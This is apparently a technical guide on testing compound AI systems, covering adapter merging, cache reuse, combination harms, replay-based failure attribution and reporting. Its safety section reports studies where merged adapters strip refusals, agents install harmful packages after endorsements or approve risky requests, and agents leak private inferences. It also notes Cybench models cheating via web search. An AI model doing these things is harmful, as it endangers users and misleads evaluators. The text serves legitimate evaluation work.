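A multiplier sets the strength of an adapter's correction, and results can depend heavily on it. In *LatentSkill*, the success rate on familiar ALFWorld tasks was 43.6% with the adapter off, 74.3% at a multiplier of 0.6 and 22.9% at 1.2. The best multiplier also varied by task. On unfamiliar tasks that involve heating an object, the success rate at 0.6 was almost 22 points lower than at the best multiplier. A merge that fails at one multiplier may work at another, so testers should try several on development tasks and measure the final score on new tasks.

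"Averaging" two adapters can also mean two different calculations. Bohdal and colleagues average the B matrices and the A matrices separately and then multiply them:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each adapter's own correction is now at quarter strength, and two new terms mix the adapters. Averaging the corrections themselves would give ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂), with no mixed terms.

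The mixed terms depend on details that make no difference when an adapter runs alone. Suppose the matrices are single numbers. An adapter with B = 2 and A = 3 gives the same correction, 6, as one with B = 6 and A = 1. If a second adapter has B = 1 and A = 2, averaging the B values and the A values separately gives 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 with the first version and 3.5 × 1.5 = 5.25 with the second. Li and colleagues rewrote real adapters in equivalent forms and found that scores after composition shifted by 2.8 points on average. Putting every adapter into one standard form first reduced the shift to 0.7 points. Testers can make the same check by rewriting an adapter, confirming that its outputs don't change when it runs alone, and then merging it again.

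The order in which adapters are merged doesn't affect a plain sum, apart from rounding, but it does matter when a team averages them one at a time. If the team averages two adapters and then averages the result with a third, the last adapter gets half of the total weight and the others get a quarter each. Order also matters when one adapter learns several skills one after another. Shi and colleagues trained a shared adapter on planning, searching and writing in all six possible orders. Later training erased about half of the initial gain in writing, and tripling the adapter's rank didn't reduce the overall loss. They used only one seed, so testers who repeat the comparison should run each order with several seeds to separate the effect of order from random variation in training.

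### Cached context

After a switch, the model's cache may still hold results, called keys and values, that were computed with other weights. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) explains that an adapter can change the weights used to compute them. The base model's cache may therefore differ from the one the adapter would have produced for the same text.

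Two runs can have the same text, files and active adapter but different caches, because different weights processed the earlier text. Evaluators can't detect this kind of path dependence from transcripts and file records.

Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, measured the effect with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The base model processed all but the last token of the prompt, and then an adapter took over and wrote the answer. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 49.8%, compared with 54.4% when the adapter processed the whole prompt. With an adapter from a second training seed, the loss was only 0.8 points and could have been due to chance. When the model answered questions from supplied passages, reuse made no clear difference with 700 tokens of context but lowered the score by 6.6 points with about 2,000.

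Part of the loss in mathematics may come from longer answers. With the reused cache, 30% of answers reached the length limit, compared with 15% without it. With the limit doubled, the measured loss fell from 4.6 to 3.0 points, although Rajput couldn't rule out chance as the cause.

These errors can be hard to notice by reading the answers. *KVShareArena* (2026) tested a trained adapter for reusing caches on caches from a different version of the model. Where quality fell, the answers were still fluent but got facts wrong, such as naming the wrong actress or turning a yes into a no. Testers should therefore score answers on factual accuracy rather than style.

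The check has three conditions, all with the same text and the same adapter writing the answer:

1. The adapter processes all of the text itself.
2. The harness saves the adapter's own cache, reloads it and continues.
3. The harness loads a cache that other weights produced.

A difference between the first two conditions suggests a software fault or small rounding differences. In Rajput's version of this control, 3 of 120 answers differed in correctness. A larger difference between the second and third conditions would come from the mismatch between the cache and the adapter.

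Rebuilding the cache after every switch, as Shi and colleagues do, avoids the mismatch. In a timing test on 50 tasks, changing adapters and handling the cache took 2.8% of the running time with a fixed order and 8.2% when the model chose. In *LiveLoRA*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of that work by converting the old cache to match the new adapter. They prove that the result equals a full rebuild in exact arithmetic, but only for adapters with a restricted design that leaves the model's lower layers frozen. For ordinary adapters, a full rebuild is the safer reference, and testers should use it for at least part of the evaluation even if the deployed system reuses its cache.

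## Testing whether harmless parts combine into harm

Parts that pass safety tests one at a time can still cause harm together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave early evidence that people can misuse a combination of separately safe models at much higher rates than either model alone. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) found that adapters that each leave a model's refusals intact when tested separately can remove them when merged.

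Spera's theorem shows only that harmless parts can combine to cause harm. To find out whether a particular system does this, testers have to run its parts together in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes have no real consequences, and check for harmful changes.

### Counting changes instead of suspicious text

A review of a single part usually asks whether its description, code or output looks dangerous. That can be a poor guide to what a system does. Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeClawBench*, gave five models 600 adversarial tasks under four sets of safety instructions. In one set of runs, a judging model read each response and decided whether it went along with the attack. In another set, the models had working tools, and software checked the sandbox for harm to files, databases, email and so on. Matching the two sets task by task gives 12,000 pairs of results:

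| Result of the text check | Harm in the sandbox | No harm in the sandbox | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 56 | 1,778 | 3.1% |
| Passed | 291 | 9,875 | 2.9% |

Tian and colleagues emphasise that 291 of the 347 harms occurred on tasks that had passed the text check, but 85% of all tasks passed, which makes the high count less surprising. Harm rates were almost equal for tasks that passed and tasks that failed, so overall the text check gave almost no information about which tasks would cause harm in the sandbox. The judge may still have read the responses correctly, since the two sets of runs used separate model calls with different prompts and tools.

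Checking only the final state of the sandbox can also miss harm that the agent later undoes. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, therefore has a language model inspect the full record of each run, including plans and tool arguments. Software that logs every change as it happens can do part of this inspection more reliably than the model.

### SCR-Bench and its three mechanisms

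The comparison of paired skill packages by Xie and colleagues is one of three tests in their benchmark, SCR-Bench. Each test covers a different way in which one step's output can lead to harm at a later step:

| Mechanism | What carries over | Size | Conditions | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | A target, such as a file | 150 cases, 9 models | Neither package, each alone, both free, both prescribed | The second package changes the target that the first one found |
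| Trust transfer | An endorsement | 401 decisions per model, 5 models | With and without an endorsement | The agent installs a harmful package |
| Authorization confusion | Advice or findings | 118 cases, 10 models | Unrelated context, related context, strong advice | The agent approves a risky request |

In the first and third tests, each model attempts every case five times in each condition. Mentioning a harmful action or merely calling a package doesn't count as harm in any of the tests.

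### When one package finds the target for another

In the capability-flow test, one package can only find things, and the other can change them. Suppose the first package lists the files in a shared folder, including payroll.xlsx. The agent then uses the second package to change the permissions on notes.txt, which the user had named in the request. Both packages ran and the permissions changed, but the agent could have done the same without the list. If it had instead changed the permissions on payroll.xlsx, which nobody had mentioned, it would almost certainly have found that file through the list.

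This is why Xie and colleagues require both packages to involve the same target. Giving each target a random name, like the customer IDs in the refund task, would make an accidental match even less likely.

On average, harm occurred in 0% of runs with only the finding package, 1.4% with only the acting package, and 33.6% with both packages and an ordinary request. The rate with both packages varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.5 caused harm in 0.0% of these runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 91.5%, and three of the nine models were below 5%.

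Instructing the models to use both packages raised the average only slightly, to 35.9%, so the models that caused harm mostly did so without being told to combine the packages. DeepSeek-V4 completed the harmful chain in 92.5% of these prescribed runs, so a broken environment doesn't explain the zero for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 completed the chain in only 0.7% of the prescribed runs, but that figure doesn't show whether it refused or failed for another reason.

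The zero comes from 750 runs, which are repeated attempts at 150 cases. If each case counts only once, the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. If all 750 runs were independent, the limit would be 0.5%.

### When an endorsement carries over

In the trust-transfer test, an agent decides whether to install a package, in one condition after a review package has endorsed it. The rate of harmful installations rose from 1.10% without the endorsement to 83.89% with it. Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 went from never installing the harmful package to always installing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cautious, installing it in 25.19% of endorsed cases.

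The package on offer is itself harmful, so this isn't quite a case of harmless parts combining into harm. A good review of that package alone could have caught the problem. Testing the review package might also have revealed it, since endorsing a harmful package is a wrong answer. The result still shows that one wrong answer can be enough to overcome the agent's own caution.

The two conditions can't distinguish an agent that responds to the favourable verdict from one that treats any completed review as a sign that it can proceed. Testers could tell these apart by adding a condition in which the review package returns an unfavourable or irrelevant result.

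### When advice passes for permission

In the third test, agents decide on risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and human resources. The models approved 15.7% of requests when given unrelated context, 27.0% when given an ordinary description of a related task, and 34.0% when given strong advice, but not formal authorisation, from another package.

Only the last of these conditions includes an advisory package. The rise from 15.7% to 27.0% therefore shows that context affects approvals, but it isn't evidence that packages combine into harm. The package itself probably adds closer to the remaining 7 points.

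Xie and colleagues also tested advice that contained only plain findings, using the 52 cases that met a stricter audit rule. On those cases, the approval rates were:

| Context | Risky requests approved |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 14.6% |
| Related task description | 35.1% |
| Plain findings from a package | 18.4% |
| Strong advice from a package | 39.6% |

Models approved about half as many risky requests when given plain findings as when given only the task description. Passing findings along a chain without a verdict may therefore do little harm. But the four conditions could differ in other ways, so a tester who wants to rely on this result should keep the task description the same and change only the advice.

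### Safe in one test, unsafe in another

The results for each model show why a single test isn't enough:

| Model | Capability flow, both packages free | Trust transfer, with endorsement | Risky approvals, unrelated context | Risky approvals, strong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
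| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% | Not tested | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% | Not tested | 20.1% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | Not tested | 2.9% | 17.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | Not tested | 26.9% | 43.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | Not tested | Not tested | 47.3% | 88.4% |

Opus 4.5 appeared safest in the capability-flow test, but it installed the harmful package every time a review endorsed the package, a risk that a team running only that test would have missed. GPT-5.4 rarely acted on targets that another package had found, and strong advice didn't make it approve more risky requests, but it installed the harmful package 96.5% of the time when a review endorsed it.

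The overall averages for the three tests aren't directly comparable, because only five models took all three. Those five average 22.2% for capability flow, 83.9% for trust transfer and 24.1% for risky approvals with strong advice. The averages across all models that took each test are 33.6%, 83.9% and 34.0%, respectively.

None of these percentages estimates how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Xie and colleagues built every case to contain an opportunity for harm, and the files, services and package market were all mock-ups. Real systems may have permission checks that would stop the action, or many more packages to choose from, making the agent less likely to pick the harmful pair.

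### Risky pairs among real packages

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for risky combinations in a public registry instead of building them. They used a program to label 1,520 skill packages with capabilities such as reading files or sending data over a network. They defined ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files together with sending data. By themselves, 651 of the packages had no forbidden combination. These form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of the pairs had a forbidden combination once the program pooled their capabilities.

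Most of these flags were false alarms. After reviewing a sample of 200, Wang and colleagues estimated that only 18.2% were real risks, with a 95% interval of 11% to 27%. Words in a package's documentation often triggered the labelling program, even in phrases like "no API keys needed". The estimate depends on one reviewer, who saw two language models' verdicts before making a judgment.

Even a real risk of this kind means only that the system has the necessary capabilities. To find out whether the packages make harm more likely, Wang and colleagues kept an openly harmful request the same and changed which packages were present. Six models each answered three times in every condition:

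| Packages present | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One of the pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other one | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated packages | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The risky pair didn't increase compliance. If testers had run only the last condition, they could have blamed the packages for a result that came from the request and the model.

This doesn't contradict SCR-Bench, where the free condition uses an ordinary request and the harm appears mainly when both packages are available. SCR-Bench tests whether a combination leads to harm that nobody asked for, while the other study tests whether it makes a system more willing to obey a harmful request. Testers should include a condition with two unrelated packages in both kinds of test, because having more packages can itself change a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues scored this comparison on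 what the models wrote, not on tool calls, so testers also need to repeat it in a sandbox.

### Harm that leaves nothing changed

Some combinations cause harm only by revealing information. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that prepares an expense report for a user's manager. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching calendar entry, a contact card for a recruiter at a rival company, and a search about non-compete agreements. Each is unremarkable alone, but together they suggest that the user is looking for another job, and the agent includes this inference in the report. Nobody attacked the system, and a check for damaged files would find nothing wrong.

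Their benchmark has 1,000 such cases. A case is valid only if the conclusion is sensitive and no single tool output is enough to support it, but two or more together are. These conditions are equivalent to testing each package alone before testing the pair. A language model and an audit procedure decide whether an output supports the conclusion, so the conditions are only as reliable as those judgements.

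Across six models, agents completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The cases are synthetic, and every tool output that the task requires also contains one piece of the private conclusion, so an agent that completes the task always collects all the pieces. The 88.6% measures how often agents reveal a conclusion in that situation, not how often the situation arises.

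### Adding up the risk of many paths

A system can have many paths that are each unlikely to cause harm. Xie and colleagues give a formula for combining their risks:

R = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

Here N is the number of paths of a given length, and r is the average risk per path, meaning the activation rate multiplied by the chance of harm once the system is on the path. If r is 0.1% and there are 1,000 paths, then

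R = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The calculation treats the paths as independent, but they rarely are, because they share a model, a harness and often the same tools. With the same risk per path, the total could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. If one faulty permission check causes all the harm, the 1,000 paths might all cause harm in the same runs, and the total would be 0.1%. The total reaches 100% if no two paths cause harm in the same run, because their risks then add up.

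The formula can also overstate the risk when components are added. If a new package creates 1,000 more paths that the agent never takes, a tester who keeps r at 0.1% and doubles N would calculate a risk of 86%, even though the risk hasn't changed. The correct average is now 0.05%, which gives 63% again. The tester would need to measure the new paths to use the formula correctly, and it would usually be easier to estimate the total risk directly from complete runs.

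Xie and colleagues describe the formula as an approximation for risk accounting and don't claim that real failures are independent. It can show that a small risk per path is compatible with a large total risk, but it can't forecast how often a particular system will cause harm.

### Testing combinations or limiting what parts can pass on

One objection to this kind of testing is that it can't keep up with the number of combinations. The 651 packages that passed individually form 211,575 pairs and about 45.8 million groups of three. Running one test case per pair under SCR-Bench's five conditions, five times each, would take about 5.3 million runs. Ding makes the same point about adapter repositories, where the work of checking individual adapters grows in proportion to their number but the work of checking pairs grows with its square.

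The objection is strongest for a public registry. The operator of one system has to consider only the packages installed there. Twenty packages form 190 pairs, which would take 4,750 runs at 25 runs per pair, and adding another package creates only 20 new pairs. Many teams can manage that many runs, although they would still leave out longer chains and most variations in the task.

The alternative is to limit what parts can pass to one another. Wang and colleagues suggest giving packages separate permissions for files and networks, and asking the user to confirm before data moves from a file-reading package to an unrelated one with network access. They also point to a scheme in which each piece of data carries permissions that can only shrink as it moves along a chain. These limits apply to combinations nobody has listed, including ones with packages that don't exist yet.

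Blocking every suspicious combination would be too crude. If 22.25% of pairs trigger a flag, a system with 20 packages would have about 42 flagged pairs on average, most of them false alarms. If users had to confirm every flagged pair, they would probably learn to click "yes" without reading.

Limits also work better against some mechanisms than others. For trust transfer and authorization confusion, the harness can require an approval record that only the user can create. The model might still treat a false endorsement as real, but it couldn't install the package without that record. Capability flow is harder to restrict because users often want the agent to find a target and act on it, for example when deleting duplicate files. Limits on individual tools are weakest against leaks like the one in the expense report. Qiao and colleagues note that access control for each tool doesn't easily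 prevent such leaks, since the agent needs every tool's output to do the job.

The case for limits is therefore strongest where an action, such as a payment or an installation, is hard to undo and the harness can enforce a clear rule. Testing combinations is more important where the parts have to exchange information freely. Limits need testing too, but a few rules are easier to test than millions of combinations. Testers can run the same chains with and without a rule, and count the harmful changes it prevents and the ordinary tasks it stops the agent from finishing.

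## Finding which step or part produced the result

When a chain fails or causes harm, the step where the problem appears may only be passing on an error from an earlier step. Evaluators can look for the source by returning to an earlier point in the run, changing one thing and letting the system continue. This works only if they recorded enough of the original run to restore that point.

### What to log

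| Record for each step | Details that are easy to lose |
|---|---|
| Prefix | The exact text the model received, after any shortening by the harness |
| Router choice | The options the router rejected, with their scores |
| Adapter state | Version, multiplier, merged or switched, and which weights produced the cache |
| Tool call | Arguments, raw output, and the part of the output that reached the model |
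| Versions | A hash for each adapter, tool, skill package and harness, and the date for hosted models |
| Randomness | The seed and the current position in the random sequence |
| Environment | Snapshots of files and databases before and after the step |

A tester needs the rejected options to know what else the router could have done. If a comment is missing from the prefix, the tester also needs the raw tool output to tell whether the tool or the harness dropped it.

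The position in the random sequence matters because a seed determines only which sequence of random numbers a program uses, not how many of them it has already used. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed program, so the model couldn't cause any differences. Even with the right seed, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20%. Saving the position in the sequence removed every difference.

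Five restored copies of each state always matched one another, so comparing the copies wouldn't have revealed the problem. The final grades were also the same in every case. Testers should therefore replay a run unchanged and compare it with the original step by step before interpreting any other replay.

### Replaying a run with one choice changed

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, SymTrace, that returns a system to an earlier step. SymTrace restarts the system and supplies the recorded result of each model and tool call until the system reaches the chosen step, stopping if a request differs from the recorded one. From the chosen step onwards, the models and tools run live. The tester then compares continuations with the original choice against continuations with one choice changed, as in the router test.

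Suppose a system does the revenue task in this order and reports 82 euros per employee instead of 82,000:

1. The small model lists the folder and finds company.yaml.
2. The router switches on the conversion adapter. The small model writes a script that creates company.json without the comment "thousands of euros", and the workspace deletes company.yaml.
3. The small model searches company.json for the revenue and gets 4100.
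4. The large model writes a program that divides 4,100 by 50, and reports the answer.

The failure appears at step 4, so the large model looks responsible. The tester restores the state before each step and lets the system choose again from there, 20 times per step:

| Restart point | Runs that report 82,000 |
|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 6 of 20 |
| Before step 2 | 6 of 20 |
| Before step 3 | 0 of 20 |
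| Before step 4 | 0 of 20 |

The large model can't recover at step 4 because the unit is no longer in the prefix or the files. Restarting before step 2 sometimes works, because the small model sometimes writes a script that keeps the comment as a separate field.

Step 1 seems to matter as much as step 2 only because restarting from step 1 also repeats the conversion. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this problem and recommends choosing the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome, in this case step 2.

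The tester can now vary the parts involved in step 2:

| Choice at step 2 | Runs that report 82,000 |
|---|---|
| Repeat the original script | 0 of 20 |
| New script, small model with adapter | 6 of 20 |
| New script, small model without adapter | 15 of 20 |
| New script, large model | 16 of 20 |

The tester should judge the adapter by comparing 15 with 6, not with 0, because fresh attempts with the adapter on would have succeeded six times anyway. The difference suggests that the adapter makes the model more likely to drop the comment. The best repair may still be elsewhere, such as stopping the workspace from deleting the original file.

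*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a similar comparison to score models that diagnose failures. Its 62 failed runs come from a simulated online shop, where small models handle refunds, orders and stock. Each of 13 diagnosing models read a failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The original agent then continued five times after the replacement and five times after its own action.

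Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between the 13 models was statistically clear after correction for multiple comparisons. The control runs are essential because repeating the original action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports that replacing single steps repaired 42.7% of failed runs, but some of those runs might have recovered without the repair. Canale and Soulis note that earlier replay methods lack this kind of control.

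In one case from the shop, an agent handling a late-delivery claim sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43. Seven of the models proposed a better email, and all five continuations from each new email succeeded, compared with one of five after the original. Another model changed a refund at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five after the original refund. Five runs are too few to show that this change did harm, but it wasn't a reliable repair.

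### What replay can miss

Hosted models can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah explains that the provider's arithmetic can vary with the number of requests it processes together. A single rerun is therefore weak evidence of whether a repair worked. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

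A rerun can also get the right answer without fixing the problem. One task in their study was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because the web pages it extracted didn't contain the data. A rerun also lacked the data but gave the accepted answer of 30% by relying on general weather patterns.

Replaying the recorded steps reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. SymTrace reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for complete reruns. The recorded part matched exactly every time, but the models and tools could still behave differently afterwards. In one replay, a Wikipedia service that had worked in the original run refused a request because it had received too many requests. Recorded responses can't prevent this after the changed step, since the system may make requests that aren't in the recording.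 A simulated service avoids the problem, and is also safer when a tool sends money or deletes data.

Changing one step at a time can give misleading results when a failure has two causes. Suppose the conversion drops the unit, and the search skips a backup file that still has it. Correcting either mistake would fix the answer, so each appears fully responsible, and their shares of the blame add up to 200%. Now suppose the conversion drops the unit and the large model always divides by the wrong number of employees. Correcting only one mistake still leaves a wrong answer, so neither appears to matter.

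Testers can find the second kind of failure by changing two steps in the same run, but an average run in ReplayRCA has 66 steps, which form 2,145 pairs. Five of ReplayRCA's 62 failures remained after every single-step repair that the models proposed. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

### Sharing a gain among components

Replay explains one run. Teams may also want to know how much each component contributes to the average success rate. Suppose they measure these rates:

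| Components available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Tool | 30% |
| Router | 20% |
| Adapter | 25% |
| Tool and router | 40% |
| Tool and adapter | 35% |
| Router and adapter | 25% |
| All three | 70% |

Together the three components add 50 points, but adding each one alone to the basic system gains only 10, 0 and 5. Removing one at a time from the full system loses 45, 35 and 30 points, which add up to 110.

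The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the 50 points by averaging over every order in which someone could add the components. For component i among n components, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. |S| is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the success rate with only those components. In the example, the gains in percentage points are:

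| Order of adding | Tool | Router | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, router, adapter | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Tool, adapter, router | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Router, tool, adapter | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Router, adapter, tool | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Adapter, tool, router | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Adapter, router, tool | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 23.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The router receives 13.3 points of credit, although it adds nothing alone. By the earlier interaction formula, combining the tool and router adds 10 points beyond their separate effects, and the router receives half of those. Another 25 points appear only when all three components are present, and the router receives a third of those.

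These shares don't predict the effect of removing a component. Removing the router would lower performance by 35 points, not 13.3, so a team deciding whether to keep it should compare 70% with 35%. With 100 independent runs in each of the eight conditions, each share has a standard error of about 3 points.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied this method to language-model agents in a benchmark called CapaBench. (TwinRouterBench is by a different Yang.) They divided an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, and ran each on either a default model (Llama3-8b-instruct) or the model under test. They evaluated the resulting 16 combinations on more than 1,500 tasks, including shopping, mathematics and robot control.

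A module's Shapley value in CapaBench measures the benefit of replacing Llama3-8b-instruct in that role, not the benefit of having the module at all. With a stronger default model, the values could be very different. Yang, Huang and colleagues report that modules with high Shapley values consistently improve performance when combined. If the Shapley values and the combined scores come from the same runs, this is partly true by construction, so the claim needs to be checked on new tasks.

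The computation required is a further obstacle. *SkillShapley* (2026), which values the individual steps written in a skill package, points out that most existing methods for estimating Shapley values assume that testing a combination takes little computation, but agents need new runs for every combination.

Shapley values for components can't replace replay, because they are calculated from success rates averaged over complete runs. An adapter with a share of 13.3 points may help at one step and do damage at another, and it may still have caused a particular failure. Shah calculates Shapley values for steps, but each combination requires replaying the run with some steps fixed and others chosen again. In a synthetic test where two steps caused a failure only together, the method gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant step almost nothing. Shah has validated the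 method only on synthetic cases.

### Asking a model what went wrong

Giving a language model the transcript and asking it to name the mistake takes much less work. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the errors from the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

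GPT-4o judged the failures in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. Reading the whole log was the most accurate way to name the responsible agent, at 53.5%, while reading step by step was the most accurate way to name the exact step, at only 14.2%. Random guesses, averaged in the same way, would score about 21% for agents and 12% for steps, so the judge was barely better than chance at finding the step. It was more useful in aggregate, since all three methods identified the agent that the experts blamed most often on the hand-built system.

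Newer models are better at this. In *CatchBench* (2026), which also has judges read a whole run at once, GPT-5.5 named the labelled step in 45% of failed runs, compared with 21% for the best method that used only the structure of the run. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed the step in about half.

But these scores depend on the labels, which may follow a convention instead of identifying a cause. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined failures in which customer-service agents often gave up. On three groups of these runs, always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. But when they checked 596 failures by replay, only 66 had a step that made the goal unreachable. In the others, the agent could still have finished the task, so the label marked where it gave up. On failures with a confirmed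 decisive step, naming the last step did little better than chance.

A judge may therefore score lower because it uses a different definition. When Naagarajan and Streif told one judge to treat the point of giving up as decisive, its accuracy on one group rose from 41% to 85%. They recommend reporting how much a judge outperforms the best rule that uses only a step's position.

Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, has better evidence for its labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the benchmark's creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because judges already diagnose them almost perfectly. Judges may do worse on ordinary failures, where several natural errors could be harder to find than one planted error.

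A model can also name the labelled step without being able to repair the run. In ReplayRCA, GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate of agreement with the step that other models chose, but its repairs ranked eighth of 13. Diagnoses can also be unstable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

Tallies of many failures can also mislead if they ignore how often each attack route was tested. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of successful attacks in a collection of agent safety tests arrived through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered their attacks that way. After adjusting for other differences, they found no clear effect of this route on whether attacks succeeded.

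Software can confirm some parts of a judge's account without a rerun. In the revenue example, it could check the logs and snapshots to confirm that the unit never entered the prefix and disappeared from the files at step 2. But testing the claim that keeping the unit would have saved the run requires a replay, and until then the cause the judge identified is only suspected.

A judge is most useful for choosing which steps to replay first. *DoVer* (2025) takes this approach, treating a diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. If each test uses 20 continuations after the original action and 20 after a replacement, testing every step of a 66-step run would take 2,640 partial runs, while testing three steps that a judge suggests would take 120. If none of the three replacements helps, the tester can try other steps or change two at once.

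## Reporting the result and testing again when a part changes

A diagnosis or success rate applies to the system evaluators tested, with the versions of its parts used at the time. Anyone who relies on the result later needs to know what those versions were and which changes would make the result out of date.

### What readers need to check a claim

A report on a chain should give readers:

- the component inventory, with versions, dates and settings, and the tools and websites that the agent could use during the test
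- the chains that evaluators covered, how they chose them, and the ones they left out
- whether the system or the tester chose the path
- the results with each component alone, with all of them and with none, as counts as well as percentages
- the limits on tokens, turns and time, and the effort spent on improving prompts and settings
- the number of different tasks, the number of runs per task, and an interval for each rate
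- the changes after which the finding no longer holds

The list of permitted tools is easy to leave out of a report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that models taking Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, sometimes searched the internet for the solutions. In at least 0.3% of the logs, the model succeeded by cheating in this way. Two teams could therefore get different scores from the same system if only one of them blocked web access.

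NIST's *New Report*, which introduces its guide to statistical models for evaluation, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can rely on unstated assumptions, mix up different notions of performance or misjudge uncertainty. An evaluation report has to state whether an interval applies only to the tasks in the test or to all tasks of that kind.

Suppose a shop's refund assistant has a small model, a large model and a router that picks one of them for each step. A short statement of results could read:

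> We tested refund assistant 2.4 from 1 to 5 September 2026 with router 3.1, the small and large models that our provider served on those dates, a lookup adapter switched on only for customer searches, and three tools: find_customer, get_credit and send_refund. The assistant had no web access and could make at most 20 model calls per run. We ran 1,000 different requests once each and let the router choose the model. The assistant sent the right refund in 940 runs, no refund in 54 and a wrong refund in 6 (0.6%, 95% interval 0.2% to 1.3%). The small model sent the refund in 20 runs, and 2 of those refunds were wrong. We then forced the small model to send the refund in 200 runs on similar requests, and it sent a wrong refund in 20 (10%, interval 6% to 15%). When we gave it the correct ID and amount in a fresh context, it sent a wrong refund in 1 of 200 runs. We did not test requests in other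 languages or refunds to several customers. These results no longer apply if anyone changes a component or if the small model sends more than 4% of refunds.

The 4% limit follows from the results. Suppose the shop tolerates wrong refunds on 1% of requests. The large model made 4 errors in its 980 runs, or about 0.4%. Even if the small model's true error rate in the chain is 15%, the top of its interval, the total stays just below 1%:

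0.04 × 15% + 0.96 × 0.4% ≈ 0.98%

This ignores the uncertainty in the large model's rate, so a cautious shop would choose a lower limit.

A sales team would be overclaiming if it shortened the statement to "Our refund assistant is 99.4% safe, and every component passed its tests." The 99.4% includes 54 runs in which the customer got no refund, and the shop tested only for wrong refunds, not for other harms such as exposing customers' records. The small model passed its isolated test but made 20 times as many errors in the chain. The low overall error rate depends on the router rarely using that model for refunds.

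### Choosing what to rerun

There is no standard procedure for deciding which chains to test again after a change, but the graph of links between components is a good starting point. Testers begin at the changed component and follow the links forward to every outcome they lead to. Any chain along these paths could now give a different result.

| What changed | Chains to rerun | An effect that is easy to miss |
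|---|---|---|
| Tool | Those that call it or use anything it changes | A reworded error message reveals a secret or stops helping the agent recover |
| Router | Those with a step it can route | A rare path becomes common |
| Switched adapter | Those that switch it on | A later step receives its output in a new form |
| Merged adapter | All that use the merged model | The model gets worse at steps unrelated to the adapter |
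| Model | All that use it | Prompts tuned for the old model no longer work well |
| Harness | All | A comment that used to stay in context disappears |

Following every link can select almost the whole system. Adding a tool, for example, often adds its description to every prompt. Testers can then rerun in full the chains that use the changed component or anything it alters, and run a fixed sample of the others. If the change broke 5% of those other chains, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one broken chain:

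1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

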